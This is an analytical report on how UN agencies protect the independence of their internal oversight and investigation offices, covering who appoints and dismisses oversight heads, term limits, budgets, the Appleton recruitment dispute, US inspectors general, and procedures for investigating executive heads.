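The indicators vary a lot in importance. Nearly every organisation had an annual report, which takes little power from an executive head. Far fewer executive heads had given up the power to choose or dismiss the head of the oversight office without the governing body's consent. Besides the Secretariat, only the World Food Programme (WFP), the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), ICAO, WHO, WIPO and WMO required the governing body's approval for an appointment. Even this list may be too long, because FAO's charter, according to Roscher's own annex, requires only consultation with a committee of member states. At WMO, the president gives the approval on behalf of the Executive Council.

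The ILO and the UN's education and culture agency, UNESCO, had to consult the governing body but did not need its agreement. Consultation still has some value, since an executive head may not want to dismiss someone against the stated wishes of the states that fund the organisation. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the governing body had a say in the appointment but not in dismissal. At UNHCR, the refugee agency, it had a say in dismissal but not in the appointment. If an organisation will accept only one, a say in dismissal is probably better, because without it a governing body cannot protect a good investigator it helped to choose.

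Unrestricted access means that the head of the oversight office can approach the governing body at any time without going through the executive head. The oversight heads at FAO, IAEA, ILO, IMO, ITU, UNESCO, UNHCR, UNICEF, UNIDO, UNRWA and WMO had no such right, and neither did the WHO office in its work for UNAIDS. Most of them presented their report and answered questions at a yearly meeting, but a yearly meeting may come too late for an investigation already under way.

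At UNDP, UNFPA (the population fund), UNOPS and UN-Women, the oversight head had direct access to the governing body, but the executive head could appoint and dismiss that person without the governing body's consent. At FAO and WMO, the executive head needed that consent, but the oversight head did not have direct access to the governing body. Only the Secretariat, WFP, WHO, WIPO and ICAO had both safeguards, and ICAO's office did not handle investigations.

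Eight of the 14 indicators concern the audit and oversight committee, so counting how many each organisation meets would be misleading. An organisation without a committee does badly on all eight, while one with a compliant committee can do well on most of them without giving its investigators much protection. The indicators also describe rules rather than practice. At WMO, for example, the committee's chair helped to draw up the shortlist and interview candidates for oversight head, but no rule gave him a role, so a future Secretary-General could leave the chair out.

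Roscher made two recommendations based on the results, with a deadline of the end of 2021. In Recommendation 5, she asked governing bodies to require their approval for both the appointment and the removal of the oversight head. She also asked for terms limited to five to seven years, preferably non-renewable, a ban on later employment in the same organisation, and unrestricted access to the governing body and the committee. Recommendation 6 would let every committee review the office's independence, budget and performance, and issue recommendations. The JIU had largely anticipated both recommendations in its 2006 report on gaps in oversight.

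### WIPO and IMO

The UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, and its shipping agency, IMO, are near opposite ends of the range. The table shows their rules as they stood in 2020.

| | WIPO | IMO |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Director-General, if the oversight committee and a committee of member states endorse the choice | Secretary-General alone |
| Removal | Director-General, with the same two endorsements | Secretary-General alone |
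| Term | Six years, not renewable | No limit |
| Later jobs in the organisation | Not allowed | Generally not allowed, but the Secretary-General can make exceptions |
| Access to the governing body | Unrestricted | No formal right |
| Annual report | To the General Assembly of WIPO, through its budget committee | Summary on the website |
| Audit and oversight committee | Yes, with an advisory role to the member states | None |
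| Opening a case | No approval needed | No approval needed |

Under WIPO's terms of reference, the oversight committee reviews the vacancy announcement for the oversight director and the list of pre-screened candidates. These are sensible points at which to check, because a Director-General who wanted a friendly director could write the job requirements to fit one person, or remove the strongest rivals before any interview. Member states then have to endorse the choice.

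WIPO reached these rules gradually. In one revision of its charter, it proposed a single six-year term, in line with the JIU's advice. A later proposal would extend the non-renewable term to six years for future directors, to match the external auditor's, and allow dismissal only "on specific grounds". The limit on dismissal matters because the Director-General would have to name a ground, which the committee could then check.

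At IMO, the Secretary-General could dismiss the head of oversight without anyone's consent. The head had no committee to turn to and no formal right to address the council. A charter that lets the head open a case without permission gives much less independence if the Secretary-General can replace the head during the case. The exception to the ban on later employment also weakens that independence, since the Secretary-General could offer another job to the official who might have investigated him. A committee is a considerable expense for an organisation as small as IMO, though.

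However, WIPO's rules protected the unit's director only in cases that reached the director. The Director-General still screened complaints of harassment and discrimination. Secure tenure for the head of a unit does little for its independence if other offices decide which complaints it receives.

The rules have changed little in the cases on record since 2020. WIPO (2021) proposed amendments to its charter, but their stated aims were to follow an outside assessment of its audit work, reflect a changed staff rule and match its policy on sanctioning vendors. ICAO has probably gained more protection by handing its investigations to OIOS, because ICAO's Secretary-General cannot dismiss the head of OIOS. A small organisation can get the protections of resolution 48/218 B in this way without rewriting its charter.

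### Committees that answer to the executive head

An audit and oversight committee is meant to give a second opinion. It usually consists of a few outside experts who can recognise a sound investigation, which the delegates on a governing body may not be able to do. It can also meet more often than the governing body, and in private. Its usefulness depends on whom it advises.

Roscher found that the committees at UNDP, UNFPA, UNICEF, UNOPS, UNRWA, UN-Women and UNESCO did not themselves meet the criteria for independence. UNDP's committee, for instance, had no direct reporting line to the governing body and no formal role in advising it. IAEA, IMO, UPU, UNAIDS and the World Tourism Organization had no committee.

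UNICEF shows how a dependent committee affects investigators. In 2020 its Executive Director appointed the head of internal audit and investigations, and could dismiss that person after consulting the committee. The governing body had no say in either decision. If the head believed that the Executive Director was planning a dismissal to stop an inquiry, the head could raise this freely with the committee, but the committee's advice would go to the Executive Director. The head did not have unrestricted access to the governing body. UNICEF met several of the 14 indicators even though the head's route for raising such a concern led back to the Executive Director.

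Such a committee may still do some good. Its members usually have reputations outside the organisation, and an executive head might hesitate to ignore them if they could resign in protest. But this relies on members having the courage to resign, while a committee that reports to the governing body can put its objection in a report.

An independent committee also has to be consulted. UNIDO's committee advised the member states, but the Director-General could decide whether to consult it on appointing or dismissing the oversight head. The ILO's rules allowed but did not require a request for the committee's advice. An executive head may well prefer not to ask for an outside opinion in the cases where it would be most useful.

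### One term of five to seven years

Since 2006 the JIU has repeatedly recommended that heads of oversight offices serve one term of five to seven years and then leave the organisation. By 2020 eleven organisations had some kind of term limit. Roscher counted only five whose terms were non-renewable: the Secretariat, UNHCR, IAEA, UNESCO and WIPO. The IAEA is on the list because a seven-year limit normally applies to all its staff. In November 2019 FAO approved a single seven-year term, starting in 2020.

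UNDP, UNFPA and UNICEF allowed a second five-year term, and WFP a second four-year term. A renewable term threatens independence most when the executive head alone decides on renewal. In the fourth year of such a term, an oversight head might receive a complaint about one of the executive head's closest advisers. Opening a case could cost the oversight head another five years of salary, and the oversight head would know this without being told. If the complaint is vague, sending it to human resources would be easy to justify. This pressure can exist even if the executive head has done nothing wrong.

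A non-renewable term removes that pressure, and a ban on later employment stops the executive head from offering a better job instead. Roscher also suggested considering only external candidates, because an internal one might have to investigate former colleagues. She expected regular changes of head to bring in new expertise and increase staff trust.

The people she interviewed gave several reasons against it. Experienced investigators and auditors may prefer a long-term job, and outsiders may not want to spend a large part of a short term learning how the UN works. Organisations have to pay for recruitment more often. The head may also start looking for another job halfway through the term, or leave early.

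Vacancies are a related problem. Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Recommends High Priority Changes To WIPO Oversight Charter* (2016) reported that WIPO had only an acting oversight director at the time, and that the oversight committee had raised the resulting constraints at every meeting that year. An acting director may also want the permanent post, which would bring back the incentive that a single term is meant to remove.

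Job-seeking late in the term is probably the most serious objection, because it affects independence as well as efficiency. The ban on later employment covers only the same organisation. An oversight head who hopes to move to another UN agency will want good references, and executive heads in the UN system know one another. A longer term reduces this problem but does not end it. If people start looking for work two years before they leave, a five-year term gives them three years without that worry and a seven-year term gives them five.

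Roscher concluded that the advantages outweighed the drawbacks. She gave no figures on applicants or early departures, so her judgment rests mostly on reasoning about incentives and on her interviews. The incentive argument is convincing where the executive head decides on renewal, but weaker where the governing body has to approve it, as she recommended for organisations that insist on allowing a second term. The oversight head would then have a reason to please the member states, which may matter less in cases about staff but could matter a great deal in cases about a powerful country's nationals.

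The effect of a term limit also depends on the rules for dismissal. If the executive head can dismiss the oversight head at will, a single six-year term is only a maximum. In 2020, WHO had no term limit for its oversight head, but its governing body had to approve a dismissal. This protects the oversight head against removal but also lets them stay long enough to become friends with the managers they might have to investigate.

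### Inspectors general in the United States

American federal agencies have inspectors general, whose position resembles that of OIOS. Congress created them in the Inspector General Act of 1978, after the Watergate scandal. They audit and investigate an agency from within and report to both its head and Congress. There are 70 of them, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. In the cabinet departments, the president appoints them with the Senate's consent. The president can also dismiss them, but the head of the department cannot.

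The president must give Congress 30 days' written notice before removing an inspector general, which leaves time to ask questions or object in public, but Congress cannot veto the removal. Law & Crime recounts that Donald Trump dismissed several inspectors general during his first term and gave no reason beyond a loss of confidence. Congress responded in 2022 by also requiring a "substantive, case-specific rationale".

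On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. TribLive reported that each received the same two-sentence email, which cited "changing priorities", and that the 17 included all but two of the cabinet agencies' inspectors general. Congress had not received the required notice or reasons. The White House later called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

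The leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to Trump asking him to provide the notice and the reasons immediately. According to CBS News, the judge who heard the inspectors general's lawsuit noted in September that the senators had received no response. Congress had written the notice rule so that it could react before a removal took effect, which was no longer possible once the president had ignored the rule.

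Eight of the dismissed officials sued in February. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that the district judge, Ana Reyes, rejected their request for emergency relief on the day they made it. After a full hearing in March, she ruled on 24 September 2025 that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act but that she would not order him to reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs had to show irreparable harm to obtain such an order, and she found that losing 30 days of work did not meet that standard. According to PYMNTS, she reasoned that if they returned, Trump could lawfully dismiss them again after giving proper notice and reasons.

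The judge treated the notice rule as protecting about a month in office. She called the failure to give notice a statutory violation and not a "structural breach", according to Government Executive (2025). This reasoning would not carry over easily to a rule that requires approval, although the two rules look similar in a charter. Under a notice rule, the person who wants the dismissal still makes the decision. A Secretary-General who dismissed the head of OIOS without the Assembly's consent could not correct this by sending a letter and waiting 30 days, because the Assembly might refuse.

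Reyes did not decide whether the Constitution allows Congress to restrict such removals. Government lawyers had argued that the president can dismiss inspectors general "without any showing of cause". Reyes also paused the claim for back pay until the Supreme Court ruled on Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, because that case could widen the president's power to remove officials with statutory protection. Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, welcomed the finding of illegality in *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs* (2025) but acknowledged that the constitutional question remained open.

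The constitutional dispute is specific to the American presidency. Member states that write an organisation's charter, or directors who approve a company's policy, can require their own consent to dismiss the head of the unit. They can also provide that a dismissal takes effect only once they consent, so the head keeps the job and access to the files while they decide.

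## Who can open a case, and who controls the budget and the staff

Rules on appointment and removal protect the head of an oversight office from dismissal, but an executive head may still be able to forbid an investigation, keep the office short of money or block the hiring of the person who would run the case. Most executive heads in the UN system can no longer forbid investigations, but they have kept much more control over the office's budget and hiring.

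### Permission to open a case

In 2011 the JIU inspectors Deborah Wynes and Mounir Zahran found two organisations, UNESCO and ITU, where nobody could open an investigation without the executive head's explicit approval or instruction. Neither executive head had used the power by then, but the inspectors still wanted both organisations to abolish it urgently. FAO's *The investigations function in the United Nations system* (2013) reproduces their report together with the executive heads' replies.

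An executive head's veto over opening a case can do harm even if the head never uses it. Investigators who expect a refusal may not ask for approval. Asking also means telling the executive head about the complaint, perhaps before investigators have copied any files. If the accused is a trusted deputy, a careless remark from the executive head's office could give the deputy time to delete messages.

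The executive heads supported the inspectors' recommendation to let oversight offices open cases on their own authority. By 2020 UNESCO had given its office this authority, and Roscher found it missing only at ICAO, ITU and UPU. She called this a significant improvement since 2011, which seems generous because the earlier inspectors had named only two organisations as lacking it, and ITU was one of them. ICAO's oversight office did not investigate at all and UPU used a private firm, so ITU had the only oversight office with a mandate to investigate that still needed permission to open a case.

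In Recommendation 4, Roscher asked governing bodies to ensure by the end of 2021 that the heads of oversight offices could open investigations without the executive head's approval. In their January 2021 reply, the organisations objected only that the deadline was tight. They had resisted several of her other recommendations, but this one costs nothing and leaves the executive head's influence over money and hiring intact.

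### Who writes the budget

In most organisations the head of oversight submits a budget request, the finance department examines it together with all the others, and the executive head decides what to propose to the governing body. Wynes and Zahran found that no oversight office was free to decide how much money to ask for. The managers who could reduce an office's request included people whose departments it might have to investigate.

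The UN Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) first proposed a way to set oversight budgets in 2006, and the proposal has since been repeated. The oversight office would draft its own budget, based on its professional judgment of what it needed. The executive head could comment on the draft but not change the figures. The audit and oversight committee would review the draft and the comments and pass them to the governing body, which would decide.

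Suppose an office with four investigators wants six. Under the usual procedure, the finance department can cut the request to four before it reaches the member states, who may then approve the budget without knowing that the office had asked for more. Under the JIU's proposal, the member states could still choose four, but they would first see the request for six, the executive head's reasons for preferring four and the committee's opinion.

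The executive heads replied in 2012 that they should review whether investigators had enough resources themselves, taking the committee's advice into account. FAO described its own procedure in similar terms. The case for this is reasonable, since an executive head has to balance the whole budget and most departments think they need more money. An oversight office could also exaggerate the risk of fraud to obtain more posts. But the proposal would have let the executive head make this argument in the comments.

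By 2020 the JIU had softened its position on budgets. Roscher still thought an oversight office should ideally draft its own budget, but she accepted that this might not fit the organisations' budget procedures. She suggested instead that the head of oversight should have full control over the office's money and staff, within the organisation's ordinary rules. WFP's charter already gave its Inspector General this control. In Recommendation 10, Roscher asked governing bodies to review whether investigators had enough resources, using the committee's advice where one existed.

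Control over a budget protects an investigation unit less if someone else can make that budget too small. An oversight committee could tell member states about a cut, but several committees advised the executive head instead of the governing body. The UN Secretariat has a better arrangement, because its committee reviews the OIOS budget proposal and advises the General Assembly, so member states can hear from someone other than the Secretary-General. Some organisations also have no separate budget for investigations, which makes it hard for member states to see how much is spent on them.

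### More complaints than investigators can handle

Funding became a more serious problem as complaints increased. In 18 UN organisations, complaints rose from 1,868 in 2013 to 2,797 in 2017, and new investigations rose from 1,169 to 1,570. Complaints then rose sharply at several of the larger offices. The table gives Roscher's figures.

| Organisation | Complaints in the earlier period | Complaints in the later period |
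|---|---|---|
| UN Secretariat (OIOS) | 669 in 2017 | 1,387 in 2019 |
| WFP | 186 in 2017 | 584 in 2019 |
| UNHCR | 897 in July 2017 to June 2018 | 1,236 in July 2018 to June 2019 |
| UNESCO | 58 in 2018 | More than 200 in 2019 |

These figures are uncertain, since elsewhere in her review Roscher gives 1,262 reports of misconduct to OIOS for 2019. The increase also does not prove that misconduct became more common. UNHCR's inspector general thought the reasons might include management's messages about integrity and the presence of investigators in the field, which had built trust. An office that persuades staff to come forward can therefore receive more complaints than it can handle, and may lose their trust by keeping them waiting.

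The JIU suggested in 2006 that organisations spend between 0.5 and 0.9 per cent of their budget on internal oversight. Average spending was 0.41 per cent of revenue in 2017 and 0.47 per cent in 2018. An association of fraud examiners recommends that one investigator handle four or five fraud cases at a time. In 2017 an investigator had about 5 cases at OIOS, 15 at UNDP, 24 at FAO, 35 at WHO and 80 at the ILO, where a senior investigator's post was vacant. The figures for FAO and the ILO are probably too high, because both counted every complaint as an investigation case when they answered Roscher's questionnaire. WHO's figure is more worrying, because she did not list it among the organisations that did this.

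Investigations took between 6 and 12 months on average, and many took longer than their organisation's target. At UNHCR, half of the investigations completed in 2018 exceeded the six-month target. Delay can help the accused, because witnesses move away and forget details. The accused also has more time to leave the organisation, which at the Secretariat usually ends the case.

Between 2015 and 2019, the average length of an OIOS investigation fell from 15.8 months to 10.7, even though the number of investigations open at the end of the year rose from 116 to 309. Over the same period, the share of vacant posts fell from 25–30 per cent to 5–6 per cent. Filling the vacancies probably helped, although Roscher also credited better management. OIOS expected to open about 569 investigations in 2026, which suggests that its workload has kept growing.

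Several offices that could not investigate every complaint gave priority to sexual harassment, sexual exploitation and fraud, so other complaints waited longer. This order is sensible, but a complaint that a director gives jobs to friends could wait a long time. A complicated case against a director may also take as much work as several simple cases against junior staff. An executive head who underfunds the office can therefore weaken investigations of senior staff without asking anyone to drop a case.

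It is difficult to tell from published figures whether management pressure has kept cases from being opened. In the year to June 2019, UNHCR received 1,236 complaints and opened 140 investigations, about one for every nine complaints. The ratio is approximate because some of those investigations may have started from complaints received in earlier years. Preliminary assessment is supposed to remove complaints that are vague, implausible or outside the office's mandate, and UNHCR also had to deal with complaints about the staff of around 1,000 partner organisations. A low share of investigations could result from careful assessment, a shortage of staff or pressure from management.

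To distinguish between these explanations, member states would need to know why the office closed complaints and whether it opened fewer cases when the accused was senior. They could also check whether the share fell when complaints rose but the number of investigators did not. In Recommendation 9, Roscher asked for annual reports to give the number, type and nature of complaints and investigations. That would help, though she did not specifically ask for the accused's seniority. Some organisations replied that in a small agency even limited details could identify people, and suggested giving the information to the audit committee instead.

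Offices can ask for more money during the year. WFP, OIOS, UNICEF, the ILO and WHO all recruited additional investigators this way after their executive management approved the requests, but the offices still had to ask people they might investigate. Other organisations hired consultants, which Roscher considered useful for a sudden increase in cases but unsustainable as a permanent solution, because consultants need training and take their knowledge with them when they leave. Among other options, she suggested a reserve fund, which could let an office respond to a large case without asking management for more money.

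### The Procurement Task Force

A temporary unit is especially easy to end because its mandate only has to expire. The Procurement Task Force was a 15-person OIOS unit that Robert Appleton led from April 2007. Its work prompted federal corruption inquiries, according to a press article republished by Global Policy Forum. Reuters reported that the UN let the unit's mandate lapse at the end of 2008.

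Appleton's contract covered only service with the task force and ended on 31 December 2008, so nobody had to dismiss him or forbid an investigation. The 1994 resolution protected the head of OIOS, but this did not keep the task force in existence.

UN managers had some reason to be careful with the task force's findings, since even productive investigators can make mistakes. In the United Nations' *Press Conference on Leaked Internal Memo by Outgoing Under-Secretary-General* (2010), the human resources chief, Catherine Pollard, said that the administration had to decide on many of the task force's cases and respect the rights of the staff involved. She was explaining why publishing some of the reports could prejudice those rights, not why the task force had closed.

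### Ahlenius, Ban and the director of investigations

By the time the task force closed, Ahlenius, then head of OIOS, was already trying to make Appleton her director of investigations. Appleton later sued over the failure to appoint him, and the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Appleton v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2012) describes what happened.

OIOS advertised the post in December 2007 and received 73 applications, five of them from women. Ahlenius chaired a panel that interviewed four candidates and concluded that only Appleton met all the requirements. In November 2008 she sent his name to the Special Review Group, a body that reviewed senior appointments for the Secretary-General. The group refused to endorse him. It objected that she had recommended one man and no women, that all four interviewed candidates had the same nationality and that OIOS had not advertised widely. Ahlenius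 answered that the advertisement had appeared in *The Economist* and *Le Monde*, but the group still asked her to start again.

The second competition, in March 2009, attracted 68 eligible applicants. The panel interviewed four more people, including two women, and again recommended only Appleton. This time Ahlenius wrote directly to Ban, whose chief of staff, Vijay Nambiar, sent the case back to the review group. The group told her to interview four more candidates selected by human resources. OIOS assessed them on paper and rejected them all, and human resources replied that three of the rejections were wrong. In February 2010 the group told Ban that it could not make a recommendation. When Ahlenius left in July, OIOS still had no permanent director of investigations, and three of its four top jobs were about to be vacant, according to Fox News' *Departing United Nations official for oversight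 blasts Ban Ki-moon's record on accountability*.

Ahlenius saw this as part of an attempt to control her office. "You have strived to control it," she wrote to Ban about internal oversight, according to Devex's *UN Backs Ban Ki-moon Amid Leadership Controversies*. Pollard defended using the ordinary rules. According to UN News, she said OIOS had too few senior posts to justify its own review body for appointments above grade D-1, so the ordinary review group had to review them. She added that Ban had recently approved Ahlenius's choice for another senior post, from a list of three women.

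They also disagreed about her claim that Ban had tried to set up a competing investigation unit. Angela Kane, the head of management, called this "absolutely not correct" at the United Nations press conference and said member states had proposed a task force at the 2005 World Summit. But according to Devex, Nambiar said Ban's move to create a new unit was meant to strengthen the UN's ability to deal with corruption. The two answers are hard to reconcile, although neither shows that Ban wanted to weaken OIOS.

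In August 2012 the UN Dispute Tribunal largely accepted Ahlenius's account of the recruitment. The judge, Coral Shaw, found that OIOS had advertised widely enough and that Ban's policy on women candidates allowed exceptions if a manager explained them, which Ahlenius had done. The review group had treated the policy as an absolute rule and had interfered in the assessment of candidates' merits, which was not its job. Shaw therefore found its handling of both competitions unlawful.

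Shaw also held that UN rules had given the head of OIOS the power to appoint her own staff up to grade D-2, including the director of investigations. But Ahlenius had given up this power by sending her recommendation to a review group outside OIOS, because the decision then passed to the Secretary-General. Since the review group had not endorsed Appleton, Ban had not acted unlawfully by declining to appoint him. Ahlenius had used the outside group because OIOS had too few officials at that grade to form its own, and her predecessor had done the same.

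One of Shaw's findings supports an outside check on hiring, because an oversight head who can hire without any review can also favour a preferred candidate. The advertisement required at least ten years' experience as a prosecutor for a national authority, although an earlier advertisement for the post had not. Shaw thought the requirement appeared tailor-made for someone with Appleton's background, and she found no evidence that a review body had approved the criteria. Nobody had objected to them at the time, so she did not hold them against Ahlenius.

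Shaw awarded Appleton $30,000 for stress and anxiety but nothing for lost earnings (United Nations, *UNDT/2012/125, Appleton*). Both sides appealed, and the Appeals Tribunal dismissed both appeals in June 2013 (United Nations, *2013-UNAT-347, Appleton*). Appleton had lost the post, and the award came two years after Ahlenius left.

The judgment did not end the confusion about who appoints the director. Two weeks later, the executive heads wrote that the head of OIOS could appoint staff only up to D-1. In 2016 a later head of OIOS again sent her recommendation for the post to the Senior Review Group, this time with three candidates, according to the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Judgment No. UNDT/2018/029* (2018). Reviewers from other organisations' oversight offices could provide an outside check on such appointments without giving the decision to the Secretary-General.

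### Investigators who will need another job

The same problem affects ordinary investigators, who may later work for someone they have investigated. In 2011 Wynes and Zahran reported that UNHCR required almost all its investigators to rotate through other jobs in the agency. Some UNHCR staff told them that the office could not be independent under this system. WFP also had compulsory rotation but exempted investigators, arguing that their work required specialised qualifications.

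The inspectors recommended that investigators stop moving to other jobs within the same organisation and be encouraged to transfer to investigation offices elsewhere in the UN system. The executive heads agreed that compulsory rotation was unrealistic for such specialised work, but they opposed a ban on voluntary moves, which they thought did not affect independence. That view is hard to accept if an investigator is applying for a job in a department that is under investigation. A complete ban, however, would make the career less attractive, particularly in a small agency with only one or two investigator posts. A waiting period before investigators could join a department they had recently investigated would deal with the most obvious conflict and restrict them less.

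## Who investigates the head of an international organisation

The rules that protect oversight heads are mostly designed for cases where the executive head wants to shield someone else, and they give much less protection if the executive head is the accused. Suppose a director-general's assistant tells the oversight office that he has harassed her. In most UN organisations the office can open a case without his permission, and in some he cannot dismiss its head on his own. But the head of the office still reports to him administratively, so his staff may work out from travel requests which witnesses the investigators plan to meet. The legal counsel and the human resources director, who would normally handle the file after the investigation, also work for him. He or an official he appointed would normally make the final decision on discipline.

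The governing body has authority over the head of the organisation, but it is badly suited to investigating anyone. Its members are diplomats who may meet only a few times a year, and some of their governments will have campaigned for or against the head's election. They may want to suppress a complaint or use it to remove the head. Company directors face a similar difficulty when they investigate a chief executive, although a small board can meet within days.

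In 2020 Roscher described the problem as long-standing and still unresolved. It is easier to solve in the UN's funds and programmes, such as UNICEF, because the Secretary-General appoints their heads and can act against them. The specialised agencies, such as WHO and FAO, are legally separate organisations. Their own member states choose the executive head, who has no individual superior.

### Five questions a procedure has to answer

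Roscher compared the organisations' rules step by step. A complete procedure has to answer five questions:

- Who receives the complaint?
- Who makes the preliminary assessment?
- Who decides whether to open an investigation?
- Who investigates?
- Who receives the report and decides what to do about it?

The first three rows of the table rely on Roscher's review. The others mostly follow FAO's *Information Note*, a comparison prepared for its member states in September 2025, after several agencies had changed their rules.

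| Organisation | Receives the complaint | Assesses it | Decides to open a case | Investigates | Receives the report and decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most UN funds and programmes | Secretary-General or OIOS | Secretary-General or OIOS | Secretary-General or OIOS | OIOS or another body | Secretary-General |
| UNDP, under its own procedure | Director or deputy director of its audit and investigations office | The same office | The office's director | Another organisation's oversight office, chosen by the director | The director, after consulting the committee chair and the head of legal affairs |
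| WFP | UN Secretary-General and FAO Director-General | Presumably the same two | The same two | Not specified, but not WFP's own investigators | Presumably the same two |
| ICAO | OIOS | OIOS | OIOS | OIOS | Council |
| IMO | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Its own oversight office or the JIU | Council |
| ITU | Chairs of the Council and the oversight committee | Council chair, or an outside investigator at the chair's request | Council chair | OIOS or another outside investigator | Council |
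| UNESCO | Head of oversight | Head of oversight | Oversight committee | OIOS | Chair of the Executive Board, but final decision not specified |
| UNIDO (industrial development) | Head of oversight | Head of oversight | Head of oversight | The oversight office or an outside investigator | Industrial Development Board |
| UPU | Not specified | Council chair | Council chair, after consulting members | Council | Council |
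| WHO | Oversight office, which informs the oversight committee | Head of oversight, then an outside investigator | Executive Board | Outside investigator | World Health Assembly |
| WIPO | Oversight office, which informs two chairs of member state bodies | Head of oversight or an outside investigator, as the chairs decide | The two chairs | The oversight office or an outside investigator | Assembly of member states |
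| WMO | OIOS | OIOS | OIOS | OIOS | President, with a disciplinary committee, or the Executive Council |

### Heads appointed by the Secretary-General

The heads of the funds and programmes are UN staff members, and their contracts make them subject to the ordinary staff rules, including the 2017 instruction on investigations. If a fund's own investigators cannot take the case, OIOS can, or the Secretary-General can appoint a panel or another investigating body. Only the Secretary-General can decide whether to start disciplinary proceedings.

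Under this arrangement, the answer to all five questions is someone who does not work for the accused. Its weakness is that the Secretary-General appointed the accused, often with the support of a powerful government, and may be embarrassed by the choice. The fund's governing body has no formal role after the investigation, so it could not overrule him. The arrangement also cannot work when the Secretary-General is the accused.

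UNDP weakened the arrangement in October 2017 by adding its own procedure. Complaints against senior management, including the Administrator who heads the agency, can go to the director of its audit and investigations office, who assesses them and decides whether they deserve an investigation. An outside oversight office carries out any investigation, but the director chooses that office after consulting the chair of UNDP's audit committee. When the report arrives, the director consults the chair and the head of UNDP's legal office on "the best way forward".

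Roscher objected that the director should not be assessing complaints against the Administrator, who could dismiss the director. The committee was not fully independent either, and the head of legal affairs is also the Administrator's subordinate. The director could close a complaint at the first stage without anyone outside UNDP learning of it. Roscher asked UNDP to align the procedure with the Secretariat's rules. A complainant could still write directly to the Secretary-General or OIOS, but would need to know that this was possible.

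In November 2019, WFP barred its Inspector General from investigating its Executive Director. WFP belongs to both the UN and FAO, and complaints against the Executive Director go to the UN Secretary-General and the Director-General of FAO. The rule keeps the Executive Director's subordinates out of the case, but it does not set out how the two officials should share the work or what happens if they disagree.

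### Heads chosen by member states

Roscher found no formal procedure at seven organisations whose heads the Secretary-General does not appoint: FAO, IAEA, UNESCO, UPU, WHO, WMO and the World Tourism Organization. UPU and WMO did have a few provisions in the resolutions on their heads' terms of employment. At both, the council of member states would have carried out the investigation itself, although diplomats rarely know how to preserve evidence on a computer or interview a frightened witness.

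WMO has since given OIOS the whole inquiry, from receiving the complaint to deciding whether to refer the findings to WMO's president. ICAO has done much the same. The International Criminal Court also turned to OIOS over the allegations against its prosecutor, Karim Khan. Using OIOS is probably the best option for a small agency, although its member states have to accept that OIOS can close a case without asking them. At ICAO, OIOS must send a closure notice to the president of the Council, so member states can at least find out that a case existed.

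The Universal Postal Union (UPU) still relied on its old resolution in 2025. Its governing council can cancel an elected official's contract for a serious offence by a two-thirds vote. This is clearer than most agencies' rules on removal, but the resolution does not specify where staff should send a complaint.

The other agencies mostly let their own oversight office receive the complaint. Staff know the office and it has a hotline, but this means that a subordinate of the accused handles the step at which many cases end. WIPO and WHO reduce the risk by requiring the office to tell others at once. WIPO's office informs the chairs of two bodies of member states, and WHO's informs an oversight committee whose five members the Executive Board appoints. A head of oversight who wanted to please the Director-General therefore could not close the complaint without others knowing about it.

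UNIDO has no such check. Its head of oversight receives complaints against the Director-General, assesses them and decides whether to investigate, and the same office may then conduct the investigation. These rules are in a policy that the Director-General issued as a bulletin in 2021, so the Director-General can apparently change them.

UNESCO had no procedure for investigating its Director-General in 2020 but has since adopted one. The head of oversight presents the complaint to the oversight committee in a private meeting, and the committee decides whether OIOS should investigate. The committee's members come from outside UNESCO, but FAO notes that the committee reports directly to the Director-General. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), the Executive Board reads a report from its audit committee and then decides whether to open a case. According to FAO, IFAD's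 president appoints that committee's members, so an accused president will have chosen the people who advise the board.

IMO seems to have weakened its rules for investigating its Secretary-General. Roscher described a February 2019 procedure in which the oversight office assessed the complaint, the Council decided whether to open a case, and either the JIU or another UN organisation's investigators carried out the investigation. In its comparison, FAO cites a staff regulation that lets IMO's own oversight office investigate the Secretary-General "as appropriate", and reports that IMO has no specific procedures. FAO may have overlooked the 2019 procedure, in which case IMO has two conflicting rules about who investigates.

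ITU made a clearer improvement. In 2020 staff had to report the Secretary-General to the Ethics Office, which advised him on other cases, and no rule named an investigator or a final decision-maker. Complaints now go to the chairs of the Council and the oversight committee, and OIOS is the default investigator if it is available. The Council chair has a great deal of power, since the chair can open or close a case and later decides whether it goes to the Council. But the chair changes every year, which makes it harder for a Secretary-General to rely on a friendly one.

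WHO's member states argued over whether governments should be able to stop a case early. A draft from early 2025 left open whether governing bodies could close a case before investigators had established enough facts, or when there was already enough evidence for a full investigation. The process the World Health Assembly adopted later that year requires an outside investigator to review the complaint before the Executive Board votes on whether to investigate. Governments can still vote to protect a Director-General they like, but they will have the outside investigator's written assessment when they vote.

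### The six elements of a good procedure

The heads of the UN's investigation offices had already worked out what a procedure should contain. Their network, the UN Representatives of Investigative Services, drafted advice on complaints against executive heads in September 2009. The advice was still a working draft when Roscher endorsed it in 2020. According to the network, a policy should:

1. provide for an external body to investigate, and confirm which investigation standards apply;
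2. name the internal oversight body or bodies responsible for intake and the preliminary review;
3. set out how the head of that body decides whether to refer a complaint to the external investigator, by what criteria, and how the decision is communicated;
4. set out how the external investigator works and reports;
5. define the responsibilities of the governing body, or whoever else reaches conclusions on the report, and the process for doing so;
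6. protect confidentiality and whistle-blowers.

The draft also advised that the outside investigator should have no conflict of interest and be able to work quickly, and that the organisation's existing protection against malicious complaints should explicitly cover the executive head. It advised giving an oversight committee a role only if the committee's appointment and reporting line are independent of the executive head, a condition that the committees at UNESCO and IFAD do not appear to meet.

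The six elements do more to make a procedure complete than to make its early stages independent. They leave the preliminary review to an internal oversight body, which decides whether the external investigator sees the complaint. Written criteria make an unjustified refusal to pass on a complaint easier to recognise afterwards, but only if someone else reads the file. In 2020, the element agencies most often neglected was the governing body's decision. Roscher thought that the members should know in advance which factors should guide them and what they must keep confidential. Otherwise they would have to set those rules while discussing the case against the head.

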